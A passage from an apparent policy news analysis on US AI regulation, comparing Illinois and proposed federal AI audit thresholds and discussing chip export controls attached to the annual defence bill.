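Courts might then have to decide which law is stricter. The Illinois audit applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill's audit would apply to companies with much less revenue, but only if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI. A company with high revenue that spends little on AI could therefore fall under the Illinois law alone, and only the federal law might cover a start-up that spends heavily but sells little. Congress could avoid some lawsuits by letting states keep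 any audit requirement that covers companies the federal law leaves out.

States may pass more AI laws in the meantime. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Companies that want a single national standard may therefore accept stricter federal rules than they would have a year ago.

### The annual defence bill

Legislators often attach unrelated measures to the annual defence bill because Congress almost always passes it. The additions under discussion this year concern chips. Members of both parties pressed for tighter export controls after a scandal involving the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Jeffries and the current Speaker, Mike Johnson, said they supported adding chip restrictions to the bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

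Such restrictions could slow the development of powerful models in China, but they would not require anyone to test American models. Within the Commerce Department, they would add work for the export-control office that banned Anthropic's models in June, but not for CAISI.
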